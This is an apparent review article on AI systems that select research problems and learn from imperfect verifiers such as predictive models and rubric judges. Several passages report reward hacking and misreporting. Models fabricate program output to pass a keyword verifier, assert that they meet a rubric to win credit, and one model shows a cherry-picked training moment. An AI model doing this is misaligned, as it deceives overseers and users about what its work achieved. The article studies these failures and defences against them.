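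Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%. The gains persisted when both papers were linked to the same researcher and when both covered similar topics, so the models had learned more than which names and subjects attract citations.

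Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to reward another model for proposing follow-up ideas. A panel of three language models preferred the new ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. When an untrained judge supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain did not depend on what the judge had learned from citations. Nobody carried out the ideas, so they may have the same weakness that the ideas in Si's study had before anyone carried them out.

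Citations also record only what scientists published and noticed. The diamonds that Sheppard's employer threw away would not have appeared in such data. A paper may attract citations because its topic is fashionable, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important work goes unnoticed for years.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) instead uses experimental results to train small models to predict which of two ideas will perform better. Their skill carried over to a separately built dataset. Such predictions could help with the problem that Si and colleagues found, though a method can perform well on an unimportant test.

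Models do worse at picking which of two proposals an expert prefers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing.

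Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were also near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general agent tasks. This fits Stanley's view that choosing problems is a separate ability, but with so few comparisons, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. The experts themselves agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

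*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later research as the standard for judging research proposals written by language models. It gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how much of the research published in 2026 the proposals had anticipated. On average, the proposals reached 18% of the human baseline, which was how closely the 2026 papers resembled one another.

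The models anticipated problems more often than ways to solve them. In research on automating science, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals matched the problem in 3.4% of the human papers but the approach in only 0.4%. Other human papers matched the problem in 19.1% and the approach in 4.5%. Part of the gap arises because approaches are more specific, but DeepSeek was also proportionally further below the human level on approaches than on problems. This doesn't contradict Stanley, because the models were given the area to work in.

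A proposal's resemblance to later research is also a poor measure of its quality. Llama 4 Scout anticipated more human ideas than any other model tested, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Zhong and colleagues also asked the reviewers about AI proposals that nobody else had thought of, since these might be missed opportunities. On a scale of 0 to 100, these unmatched proposals scored 47 for expected success, compared with 72 for unmatched human papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the unmatched proposals were weak rather than overlooked.

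That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The reviewers were not told who had written each document, but they correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals, which may have influenced their scores. The human ideas had already led to finished papers, while nobody had tried the AI ideas. The reviewers were also, once again, predicting success from written documents.

### New kinds of problem

A model that learns from past science may be unable to pose a problem that past science has no concepts for. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls problems such as predicting protein structures "easy", even when they need a lot of engineering, because researchers know from the start what to optimize. The "hard" problem is to find new concepts, as in relativity or genetics.

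Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that today's language models are structurally incapable of telling which research problems are worth posing. Zahavy distinguishes deduction (working out what follows from a rule), induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

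The main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. There was therefore too little unexplained data to reach the new theory by induction. Einstein could not deduce the theory's starting assumptions either, because deduction itself requires assumptions. He found a crucial one by imagining what an accelerating person would feel and realizing that acceleration is like gravity. Zahavy concludes that an AI system would need a similar ability to simulate physical experience.

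The example shows a weakness in curriculum generation. A learner using Newton's theory would have predicted the planets' movements correctly almost every time. Its success rate, p, would have been close to 1, and p(1 − p) close to 0, so a generator would have dropped gravity as already mastered.

Conflicts between theories, like failed experiments, can point to a good problem. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields, and Einstein found this division unacceptable. Zahavy accepts that an AI system searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have noticed such a contradiction, much as it might find a bug in a program, but objects that noticing it does not reveal which new assumptions would resolve it. On this argument, machines might be able to find deep problems even if they cannot solve them.

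*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a related point using the example of Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory. Classical physics openly contradicted the facts, so the problem was obvious, but Planck still had to propose a physical possibility that the old theory did not contain.

The claim that language models are *structurally* incapable of such a step is harder to defend. Einstein reached a new assumption through physical imagination, but there may be other ways to reach one. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) takes up Zahavy's question for mathematics and concludes that none of the three kinds of inference alone explains where new mathematics comes from.

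Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested one part of the leap, giving up an obvious answer that does not fit. In their simplest problem, one input leads to one output through a hidden set, and the model has to say what the set contains. The obvious answer is a single element. The researchers then add three conditions: the set has at most three elements, some operation rearranges the set without disturbing its links to the input and output, and applying that operation twice restores the original order. One element must stay in place to keep the link, and two others must swap, so the set has exactly three.

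Fourteen models returned the obvious answer only once in 13,300 attempts at problems with such constraints. On one group of problems, three of the strongest models answered correctly in 159 of 162 attempts. Language models can therefore abandon a default answer and construct something the data did not contain. But Shi and colleagues gave the models the constraints and the form of the answer, both of which Einstein had to work out.

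## What can stand in for a missing verifier?

A research problem can be worth posing but useless for training AI systems because nothing can check the answers. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for a claim about how a living cell behaves, or for a judgement that an experiment was well designed. Developers who want to train on such problems have to use substitute verifiers. Some use a model that predicts an experiment's outcome. Others have a language model grade the work against a rubric, a list of criteria with a score for each.

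Ding and colleagues, who found that few automated research systems check whether their ideas are new, also ranked the ways of checking a result by how hard it is for a wrong answer to pass. Proof checkers come first, then program tests, then physical measurements and simulators. Learned reward models are fifth of eight, and a language model's own opinion is last. Nine of the 24 systems in the survey run a complete research loop on their own, but seven of those nine check results only mechanically, such as by running the code again. Physical experiments validated the loop in only one, a materials system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents. Outsiders can seldom check the results themselves, because code is available for 83% of the systems but the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result are available for only 38%.

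### A model of the cell as teacher

*rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) used a predictive model to teach biology to a small language model. All the questions have the same form: if an experimenter turns down one gene in a given type of cell, will the activity of a second gene change? A laboratory can answer any one of them, but about 20,000 human genes give some 400 million pairs for each type of cell.

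The teacher was a small neural network that Istrate and colleagues fitted to experimental results from three human cell lines. It then estimated the probability of an effect for pairs of genes in a fourth line. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, which wrote out its reasoning and then answered yes or no. Training the student required no new experiments, but it depended on the existing results used to fit the teacher.

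Suppose the teacher puts the probability of an effect at p. In the simplest way of turning this into a reward, the student earns p for answering yes, 1 − p for answering no, and nothing for failing to answer. It also gets marks for using the right format and mentioning the right terms. The student answers each question four times, and the training algorithm compares the four rewards:

Advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

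A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If p is 0.8 and the student answers yes three times and no once, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so each yes has an advantage of 0.5 and the no has −1.5.

*Reasoning with cells*, the developers' own account from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, describes the rewards as proportional to the likelihood that an answer is correct. But dividing by the standard deviation removes much of this information. If p were only 0.55, the rewards would be 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45, and the advantages would again be 0.5 and −1.5. Unless the answers also differ in their marks for format and terms, a teacher that is almost guessing affects the student's training as much as one that is nearly certain.

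Istrate and colleagues tested the student on PerturbQA, a set of questions whose answers come from real experiments. The F1 score falls when a model misses real effects or reports effects that aren't there. Balanced accuracy averages the share of real effects a model finds and the share of non-effects it correctly rejects, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
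| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| GEARS, a specialized prediction model | 0.296 | 0.588 |
| SUMMER, a language model given experimental data and biological knowledge | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| Student taught by the predictive model | 0.669 | 0.855 |
| The same, prompted to reason step by step | 0.714 | 0.889 |
| Student taught by experimental results | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| The same, prompted to reason step by step | 0.786 | 0.907 |

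The student started at the level of guessing and learned a great deal from the predictive model. It found 81% of the real effects, compared with SUMMER's 63%, but also raised false alarms on 10% of the non-effects, compared with SUMMER's 3%. Its lead over SUMMER on F1 depends on the step-by-step prompt, and Istrate and colleagues report the prompt that worked best.

Training on real experiments still gave better results than training on predictions, but the table exaggerates the advantage because the student trained on experiments had seen results from all four cell lines, including the one in the test. When Istrate and colleagues withheld that line, the two kinds of student had similar F1 scores. With only a fifth of the training data, predictions and experiments worked about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.588 and 0.578, and a mixture of the two reached 0.648. A laboratory with a modest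 set of results could therefore train a better student by adding a model's predictions.

### What the student can learn that its teacher has wrong

The reward itself does not encourage the student to correct its teacher. If an effect is real but the teacher gives it a probability of 0.3, the student earns 0.3 for correctly answering yes and 0.7 for wrongly answering no. A student that maximized its reward perfectly would answer yes whenever the teacher's probability exceeded one half, and so would copy all of the teacher's mistakes.

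Students don't maximize perfectly, however, and this can help them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from the labels of a GPT-2-level model. The student recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Existing explanations attribute such results to some advantage of the student, such as greater capacity or training that ends before it has learned all the teacher's errors. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified case mathematically. With plentiful data, the student corrected some of its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long could then make it worse.

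The kind of error matters more than the number. If the teacher mislabels scattered pairs of genes, the surrounding labels may still fit a pattern the student learned from biology texts, which it can follow instead of the wrong labels. But if the teacher is wrong about every gene in a pathway that works differently in the fourth cell line, the labels all support the same mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites theoretical work concluding that students inherit systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data allows them to correct the labels.

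In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how different verifier errors affect training. They used arithmetic problems, where they knew every right answer and could plant errors in the verifier. Moderate random errors only slowed training. Rejecting correct answers in one format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the verifier accepted answers that were close, almost every answer passed by about step 50, and accuracy stalled because there were no longer enough failing answers to compare with the passing ones.

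In another test, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled. When it was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the models learned to write imitation programs and invent their output. The verifier's overall error rate did not predict whether accuracy would stall or collapse. In one comparison, lopsided errors caused a collapse, while more numerous but symmetrical errors caused only a stall.

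The student in *rbio1* can only answer yes or no, which leaves less room for such tricks, so the main risk is that it faithfully copies its teacher. The paper's results table omits the teacher's own score, so readers can't tell from it whether the student did better than its teacher. The teachers may also be weak. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* found that simple methods outperformed the best deep-learning algorithms at predicting the effects of changing genes.

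The most encouraging evidence comes from a different teacher, a model of cells called TranscriptFormer. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative reports that a student improved on questions about turning genes down after learning from TranscriptFormer which genes tend to be active together. The student evidently applied what it had learned to a different kind of question, but applying correct information in this way is easier than detecting false information.

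In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning can broaden a model's skill. They first trained models to imitate worked examples about DNA. One small model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% to 90%, while its accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked at about 73% and then fell back to 68%. Applying reinforcement learning to strong versions of such models raised accuracy on unfamiliar pathways by about five percentage points. However, the rewards matched the real task, so the study does not show what happens when the teacher is wrong.

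A predictive teacher answers instantly, so a curriculum generator could pose any pair of genes, let the student try many times, and measure the student's success rate. But that rate would only measure how often the student agreed with the teacher. Once the student always agreed, the generator would treat the subject as mastered and drop it, including the parts where the teacher was wrong.

### A rubric marked by a language model

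A rubric can cover a whole piece of research, including the choice of experiment and whether the report is honest, whereas a predictive model can grade only the kind of answer it predicts.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) presents a set of tasks called Replica and an agent called Faraday trained on them. The tasks come from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. A Gemini model removed 310 figures that showed results, and people checked each one. In every task, the agent receives a paper with one figure missing and has an hour, with one-seventh of a graphics processor, to reproduce that figure. Many of the original experiments took far more computing, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the paper's claim.

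Claude Opus 4.7 writes a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure. A coding agent based on GPT-5.5 then has ten minutes to inspect the attempt. It can compare the result with the original figure and run the agent's code again. It gives a score between 0 and 1 on each of five dimensions, and the average is the final score:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
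- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really implements and tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its computing budget
- whether the agent followed its instructions and did not cheat

Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that plans the work and can hand the programming to GPT-5.5. During training, it made eight attempts at each task, and its reward came from three separate judgements of each attempt. By the same judge's scores, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. The 60% is the better guide to how it handles new papers, because it had trained on the machine-learning ones. On the tasks from other sciences, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

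Faraday's work was in some ways easy to recognize as better science. One task required training a network to produce precisely timed signals, and the first attempts failed. When Faraday's programming tool tried to set the network's connections by hand, Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network toward the desired signal and then picked a favourable moment in training to show.

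To check the judge, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a doctorate or were working toward one. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which averages 50% for random rankings.

| Who ranked the attempts | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
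|---|---|---|
| The rubric judge, twice | 0.66 | 83% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| The rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | about 60% |
| A simpler judge without task-specific rubrics and a person | 0.15 | about 58% |

Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which the two automatic judges disagreed most, so agreement with people may be higher on ordinary tasks. Even so, the judge agrees with itself far more than it agrees with people. This consistency helps training because random differences between judgements would otherwise hide real differences between attempts, but a consistent judge can still be wrong.

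The team then had people examine 41 cases in which the judge had put Faraday well ahead. People preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of them, more than chance would explain. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that, because the judge's scores determined which cases people saw, the result does not show whether people would prefer Faraday overall. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, one of the rivals and Faraday's programming tool. Ding and colleagues describe evidence that language models give higher marks to text that resembles their own, a bias that could have put Claude at a disadvantage.

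Every Replica task runs on a computer and already has a published answer, which the judge can see. In a first attempt to go beyond published answers, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 create 20 variants of tasks from ten papers by changing either the dataset or the claim. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. But the judge had no published figure to compare the results with, and nobody had checked whether its scores matched people's on tasks of this kind.

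Falck and colleagues regard replication as the first step in a curriculum that moves toward original research by specifying less and less of the task. Faraday's training was not adaptive, since it went through every task once before repeating any. An adaptive version could raise the difficulty as the agent improved, but at each step the judge would have less information to assess the work with.

### Why the best score is often a false success

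A small error in a score becomes large when someone picks the highest-scoring of many candidates. Suppose a laboratory compares catalysts whose true yields average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Its measurements have a random error with the same standard deviation. It tests each catalyst once and keeps the one with the highest reading.

| Catalysts tested | Average reading of the winner | Average true yield of the winner |
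|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 60.9% | 55.4% |
| 100 | 67.7% | 58.9% |
| 1,000 | 72.9% | 61.5% |

The catalyst with the highest reading is usually a good one that also got lucky, and the more catalysts the laboratory tests, the more that reading tends to overstate the true yield. If a reading above 65% counts as a success, a laboratory that tests 100 catalysts will usually report a success. But a catalyst with a reading of 67.7% has only about a 4% chance of truly yielding more than 65%.

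*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average exaggeration when the errors are purely random:

Exaggeration = (1 − h²) σ κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in readings that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the readings, and κ is how many standard deviations the best of the group typically is above the average. For 100 catalysts, h² is 0.5, σ is 7.07 and κ is 2.51, so the exaggeration is about 9 percentage points.

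Random error is a milder problem than bias. The laboratory still ends up with better catalysts as it tests more of them, and it can find the best one's true yield by measuring it again. Repeating an evaluation with the same judge does not remove the judge's bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A judge might favour long answers or answers that assert their own quality. If bias is easier to exploit than quality is to improve, training raises the score through the bias, and true quality may even fall.

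In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models learned to assert that their answers met the rubric, and the judge often gave them credit for it. When a judge regraded the answers without credit for bare assertions, the average score dropped from 0.83 to 0.42. For 41% of the questions, one trained model received full marks on all eight of its answers, so the rubric could no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones there.

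Another way to detect the problem is to have a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge that is always a little too generous would shift its scores by a constant amount, which could not make them rise while the stronger judge's scores fell. The stronger judge can also be wrong. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces this divergence in scores back to a 2023 study of learned reward models, in which optimizing the score past a certain point lowered quality as measured by a more trusted model.

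Falck and colleagues suggest that their approach may suffer less from this because the judge examines each whole attempt afterwards, so what it rewards can change from one attempt to the next. The judge can also rerun the code, which is a more convincing protection because it makes unsupported claims easy to expose. But neither would help if the judge consistently applied a mistaken idea of good science.

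Imperfect judges are more dangerous in curriculum generation because the problems keep getting harder. Suppose a judge accepts every correct answer and also 2% of the wrong ones. If the learner solves a problem half the time, only about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about 95% of the accepted answers are wrong. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts who checked accepted solutions to mathematics problems found more errors among those that had taken more attempts to obtain, and language-model judges underestimated the errors.

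The learnability signal goes wrong in the same way. A learner that makes eight attempts at an impossible problem has about a 15% chance of getting at least one wrong answer past this judge. If one gets through, the problem would be scored as one success in eight, the same as a problem that is hard but learnable. *Absolute Zero* gives the proposer the highest reward for problems that the solver answers correctly just once, so this problem would earn the maximum. A generator trained this way could come to specialize in problems for which the judge accepts wrong answers.

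### One signal to steer the search, another to judge the result

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an automated research system should not use the same score to choose its next experiment and to decide whether it has discovered anything. It should choose experiments using an easy-to-obtain signal of progress, and judge discoveries using separate, protected evidence.

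The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer looks for bugs in software by feeding it altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so crashes alone give the fuzzer little guidance. Modern fuzzers therefore also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and make further changes to inputs that reach new parts. Reaching new code helps guide the search, but the fuzzer still needs a crash or a separate error check to detect a bug.

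He and colleagues set three requirements for a signal that could be the research equivalent of reaching new code. First, it must take few resources to measure and provide useful information after every experiment, including the many that discover nothing. Second, it must correlate with real progress. Third, it must still correlate with progress when an agent tries to maximize it. Curiosity rewards can fail the third requirement, because an agent rewarded for surprise may watch static on a television. Promising signals include how badly a result contradicts the current theory and how much repeated runs disagree, but nobody has yet shown that any signal meets all three requirements.

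The protected evidence can be a hidden test, a replication, a laboratory measurement or an independent review. The search may receive a pass or fail result for a claim, but never a score or rubric that it could optimize. *rbio1* comes close to this arrangement because it was trained with guidance from the predictive model and evaluated against real measurements. With Faraday, the same judge supplied both the training reward and the win rates, and only the human rankings came from another source.

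He and colleagues tried the idea on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with altered laws. They first reviewed 31 earlier runs and found two common failures. Some agents submitted laws that did not fit their own data. Others submitted laws that fitted all their data, but they had experimented only under conditions where the wrong law and the right one gave the same results.

After every experiment, the team therefore showed the agent the mismatch between its current law and its data, in units of measurement error, and the range of conditions it had tried so far. The agent had to comment on both readings in a sentence before it continued. When the team put the same readings at the top of the prompt instead, the agent ignored them for an entire run.

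The published example is a world with three hidden kinds of particle. Without the readings, the agent tried twelve laws, and the mismatch was always more than twenty times what measurement error alone would produce. Its final law predicted the particles' movements well enough to meet the benchmark's standard, but its explanation scored 0.4. With the readings, the agent got stuck at the same point, but in the fourth round it noticed that the mismatch was far too large to be noise. Instead of collecting more of the same data, it tested whether the kinds of particle differed. The mismatch fell to about twice the noise level, the prediction error was ninety times smaller than in the other run, and the explanation scored 1.0.

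He and colleagues call this "an existence proof, not an evaluation". That is a fair description, because it compares two runs in one world, and runs on this benchmark can differ greatly by chance. The explanation score also comes from a language model using a rubric. The agent could not see the rubric or adapt to it, which protects the score from manipulation, but the model could still score explanations incorrectly.

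The proposal makes predictions that researchers could test. With the same agent, tasks and budget, a good progress signal should pick out more claims that later pass protected tests, and agents that use it to choose experiments should make more confirmed discoveries than agents that simply try many times. Using protected tests for the final verdict should also produce fewer false discoveries than using the progress signal. The proposal applies only after somebody has stated the problem. He et al. leave that step to people, along with responsibility for the evidence behind the final verdict.

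Protected evidence also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a test wrongly passes 2% of false claims, an agent that submits a hundred false claims will get about two false discoveries. If the agent revises its claims after each verdict, the test gradually becomes another signal for it to exploit. The remedy is to judge each important claim on fresh evidence, which in most sciences means paying for new experiments.

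## How should problems be chosen when each experiment is slow and costly?

A curriculum generator uses many of its trials to find out what the learner can do. If a learner solves a problem about half the time, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points (two standard errors) takes about 100 trials, because the standard error of an estimate from n trials is √(0.25/n).

Suppose a laboratory used a method like automatic domain randomization (ADR), which tests the learner at both limits of each adjustable parameter's range. With ten parameters and 100 trials at each limit, it would need 2,000 trials. If a simulator ran 1,000 trials a minute, it would finish in two minutes. A laboratory that ran 20 a day would need 100 days, and each limit would move by at most one step. OpenAI's range of cube sizes grew by about 50 steps in each direction, which would take this laboratory almost 14 years.

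Bayesian experimental design suits research where each experiment is slow and costly. It goes back to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed measuring an experiment by the information it provides. The method calculates how informative each possible experiment is likely to be before anyone runs it, so the laboratory can spend its budget on the best ones.

### Expected information gain

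The calculation starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each hypothesis before the experiment, and a model of the measurements, which gives the probability of each result if a particular hypothesis is true. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, define the expected information gain of an experiment ξ as the average amount by which its result y will reduce uncertainty about the unknown θ:

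EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, ξ)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. E_y is the average over the experiment's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a bacterium survives an antibiotic either because it pumps the drug out (hypothesis A) or because it breaks the drug down (hypothesis B), and the two are equally likely. The uncertainty is 1 bit. One test comes out positive 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. A positive result raises the probability of A to 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a negative result does the same for B. The expected information gain is therefore 0.53 bits. The table compares this test with two worse ones.

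| Test | Positive if A is true | Positive if B is true | Positive overall | p(1 − p) | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.03 bits |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 bits |

An experiment is informative only if its result depends on which hypothesis is true, and the learnability measure p(1 − p) does not account for this. If a positive result counted as a success, all three tests would get the highest possible score because each comes out positive half the time, even though the third is just a coin toss. This matters less in a maze or a mathematics problem, where a mixed record of success usually reflects the learner's skill.

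Estimating p also requires running the trials, whereas a computer can calculate the expected information gain without using any of the laboratory's budget. After each real result, the computer updates the probabilities of the hypotheses and recalculates the gain for the next experiment.

When experiments differ in cost, the usual rule is to divide the expected information gain by the cost. Test 1 provides about 18 times as much information as test 2, so test 2 is better value only if it costs less than an eighteenth as much. Even this rule overstates the value of test 2, because repeated runs provide partly overlapping information. It would take about 28 runs of test 2 to gain as much information as one run of test 1.

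Expected information gain does not measure importance. One bit of information about the width of yeast colonies counts the same as one bit about how to stop a drug-resistant fungus. To account for usefulness, people have to add their own measure of it to the calculation.

### Combining simulations with real experiments

Laboratories often want to find the best material or molecule rather than the true hypothesis. For this they commonly use Bayesian optimization. A statistical model predicts the result of each untried design and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm then chooses the design with the best prospects of beating the best result so far. After that design is tested, the algorithm updates the model and chooses again.

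*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the performance of AI-directed laboratories. The laboratories' reported improvements over comparison strategies varied by more than a factor of 100, but consistently peaked after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable parameter. With ten parameters, the peak would come after 100 to 200 experiments, or five to ten days at 20 experiments a day.

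A good simulation can further reduce the number of experiments needed. In *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation* (Gongora, Snapp and colleagues, 2021), a robot 3D-printed and crushed small plastic structures made of twisted columns, varying the number, twist, radius and thickness of the columns. The first goal was to maximize resilience, the energy a structure absorbs while it can still spring back. A standard engineering simulation predicted resilience well, so the team used its predictions as the starting point and had the algorithm learn only the difference between simulated and measured values.

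Gongora and colleagues ran three campaigns with the simulation and three without it, each with 30 experiments. After three experiments, the designs found with the simulation were about 71% better. The team estimates that the simulation cut the number of experiments needed to find a high-performing design by a factor of ten. By the end of the 30 experiments, however, the designs found with and without it were about equally good.

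The second goal was toughness, which also includes the energy a structure absorbs as it buckles and breaks. The simulated resilience values had almost no correlation with toughness, and computer tests suggested that starting from them would save no experiments. But the researchers knew that a structure had to give way below a certain force to cushion an impact, so they used the simulation to steer the robot away from designs that were too strong. They also used it to rescale the measurements so that each one was informative about more of the other designs. The robot then found structures about 15% tougher than those found by ordinary Bayesian optimization. This improvement depended on people who understood the mechanics well enough to see what the simulation could still predict.

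Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues (2024), in *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research*, examined when a cheap approximation is worth using. Their algorithm chooses both the next design and whether to test it with the approximation or a more accurate method, again by dividing the expected benefit by the cost. On three chemistry problems with existing data, this reduced the cost of getting close to the best result by up to 56–68%. When the researchers made the approximation in one problem less accurate and raised its cost to half that of the accurate method, one version of the algorithm saved only 7%, and the other did worse than using the accurate method alone.

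As a rule of thumb, Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend that the cheap source cost less than a tenth as much as the real experiment and explain more than 80% of the variation in the experiment's results. But a laboratory can't know that percentage in advance, so it has to run some real experiments to estimate it.

A simulation that is much less accurate than an experiment can still help if it is cheap enough. *Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for molecules that block an enzyme involved in some cancers. The researchers could simulate how a molecule fits the enzyme, run a quick laboratory test at one concentration, or measure the effect at many concentrations. They set the relative costs of these methods at 0.01, 0.2 and 1. The three methods' results were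 weakly correlated, but the algorithm could learn which kinds of molecule the cheaper methods were informative for.

| Round | Simulations chosen | Quick tests chosen | Full measurements chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,385 | 261 | 0 |
| 2 | 380 | 336 | 8 |

The molecule that scored best in the first round of simulations blocked only 11% of the enzyme's activity in a quick test, but the search still found several promising new molecules in about a month.

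McDonald and colleagues did not run a comparison search without the simulations, but they did compare methods on existing data for five other drug targets. Mixing the three kinds of test worked best when the molecules were diverse and the cheap tests were moderately informative. It was better to run the cheap tests on every molecule and fully measure only the top scorers when those tests were very accurate, and to use only full measurements when they were almost uninformative.

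These algorithms choose among designs for a goal that people have set. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to curriculum generation because its system also invents practice tasks. A language model builds a rough simulation of a robot's workspace. It then invents tasks that might expose weaknesses in its control programs, writes code to check whether the programs complete each task, and improves them until they do. After that, it gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total.

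After each real trial, the model replays the same program in the simulator and, if the outcome differs, corrects the simulator until it reproduces what the robot did. It then tries several repairs to the program in simulation before choosing one for the next real trial. The resulting programs succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at moving plates, folding a towel and scanning barcodes, compared with 3 for the best of four alternative methods.

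Hu and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed, using a second, independent simulator in place of the real robot. In barcode scanning, the full method succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 24% without the self-generated practice tasks and 58% without the simulated tests of repairs. The practice helped even though the programs almost always failed on their first attempt in the new simulator.

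This is good evidence that a generated curriculum can make a few real trials much more useful. But experimenting was easier for the robot than it is in most laboratories. Each trial took about two minutes, a person could put the objects back afterwards, and it was obvious whether the towel was folded.

### Hypotheses that nobody listed

Bayesian experimental design requires a lot of knowledge before the first experiment. In proposing simpler signals of progress to guide research, He and colleagues point out that a full calculation of information gain needs explicit probabilities, a defined set of possible experiments and a measure of what is useful. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar subject may have none of these.

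The calculation also assigns no value to exposing a hypothesis that nobody listed. If hypotheses A and B both predict a negative result, the expected information gain is zero, so the method never selects the test. But a positive result would show that something was wrong with both, which could be the project's most important discovery.

If the true explanation is missing from the list, the method can also keep choosing the experiments least likely to reveal the mistake. Rainforth and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line. The most informative measurements are always at the two ends, so the method takes none in the middle, where a curve would show up.

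The same thing would happen with the magnetic puck, whose drag increases with its speed. Suppose the laboratory considers every possible friction coefficient but no magnetic drag. It can launch the puck at up to 2 metres per second and measures distance equally well at every speed. With ordinary friction alone, the stopping distance would grow with the square of the launch speed, so a fast launch would separate the possible coefficients best. The method would therefore always choose a launch speed of 2 metres per second. The puck would stop after 1 metre each time, and the laboratory would become more and more certain that the coefficient was 0.20. It would never try the slower launches, whose results would contradict this.

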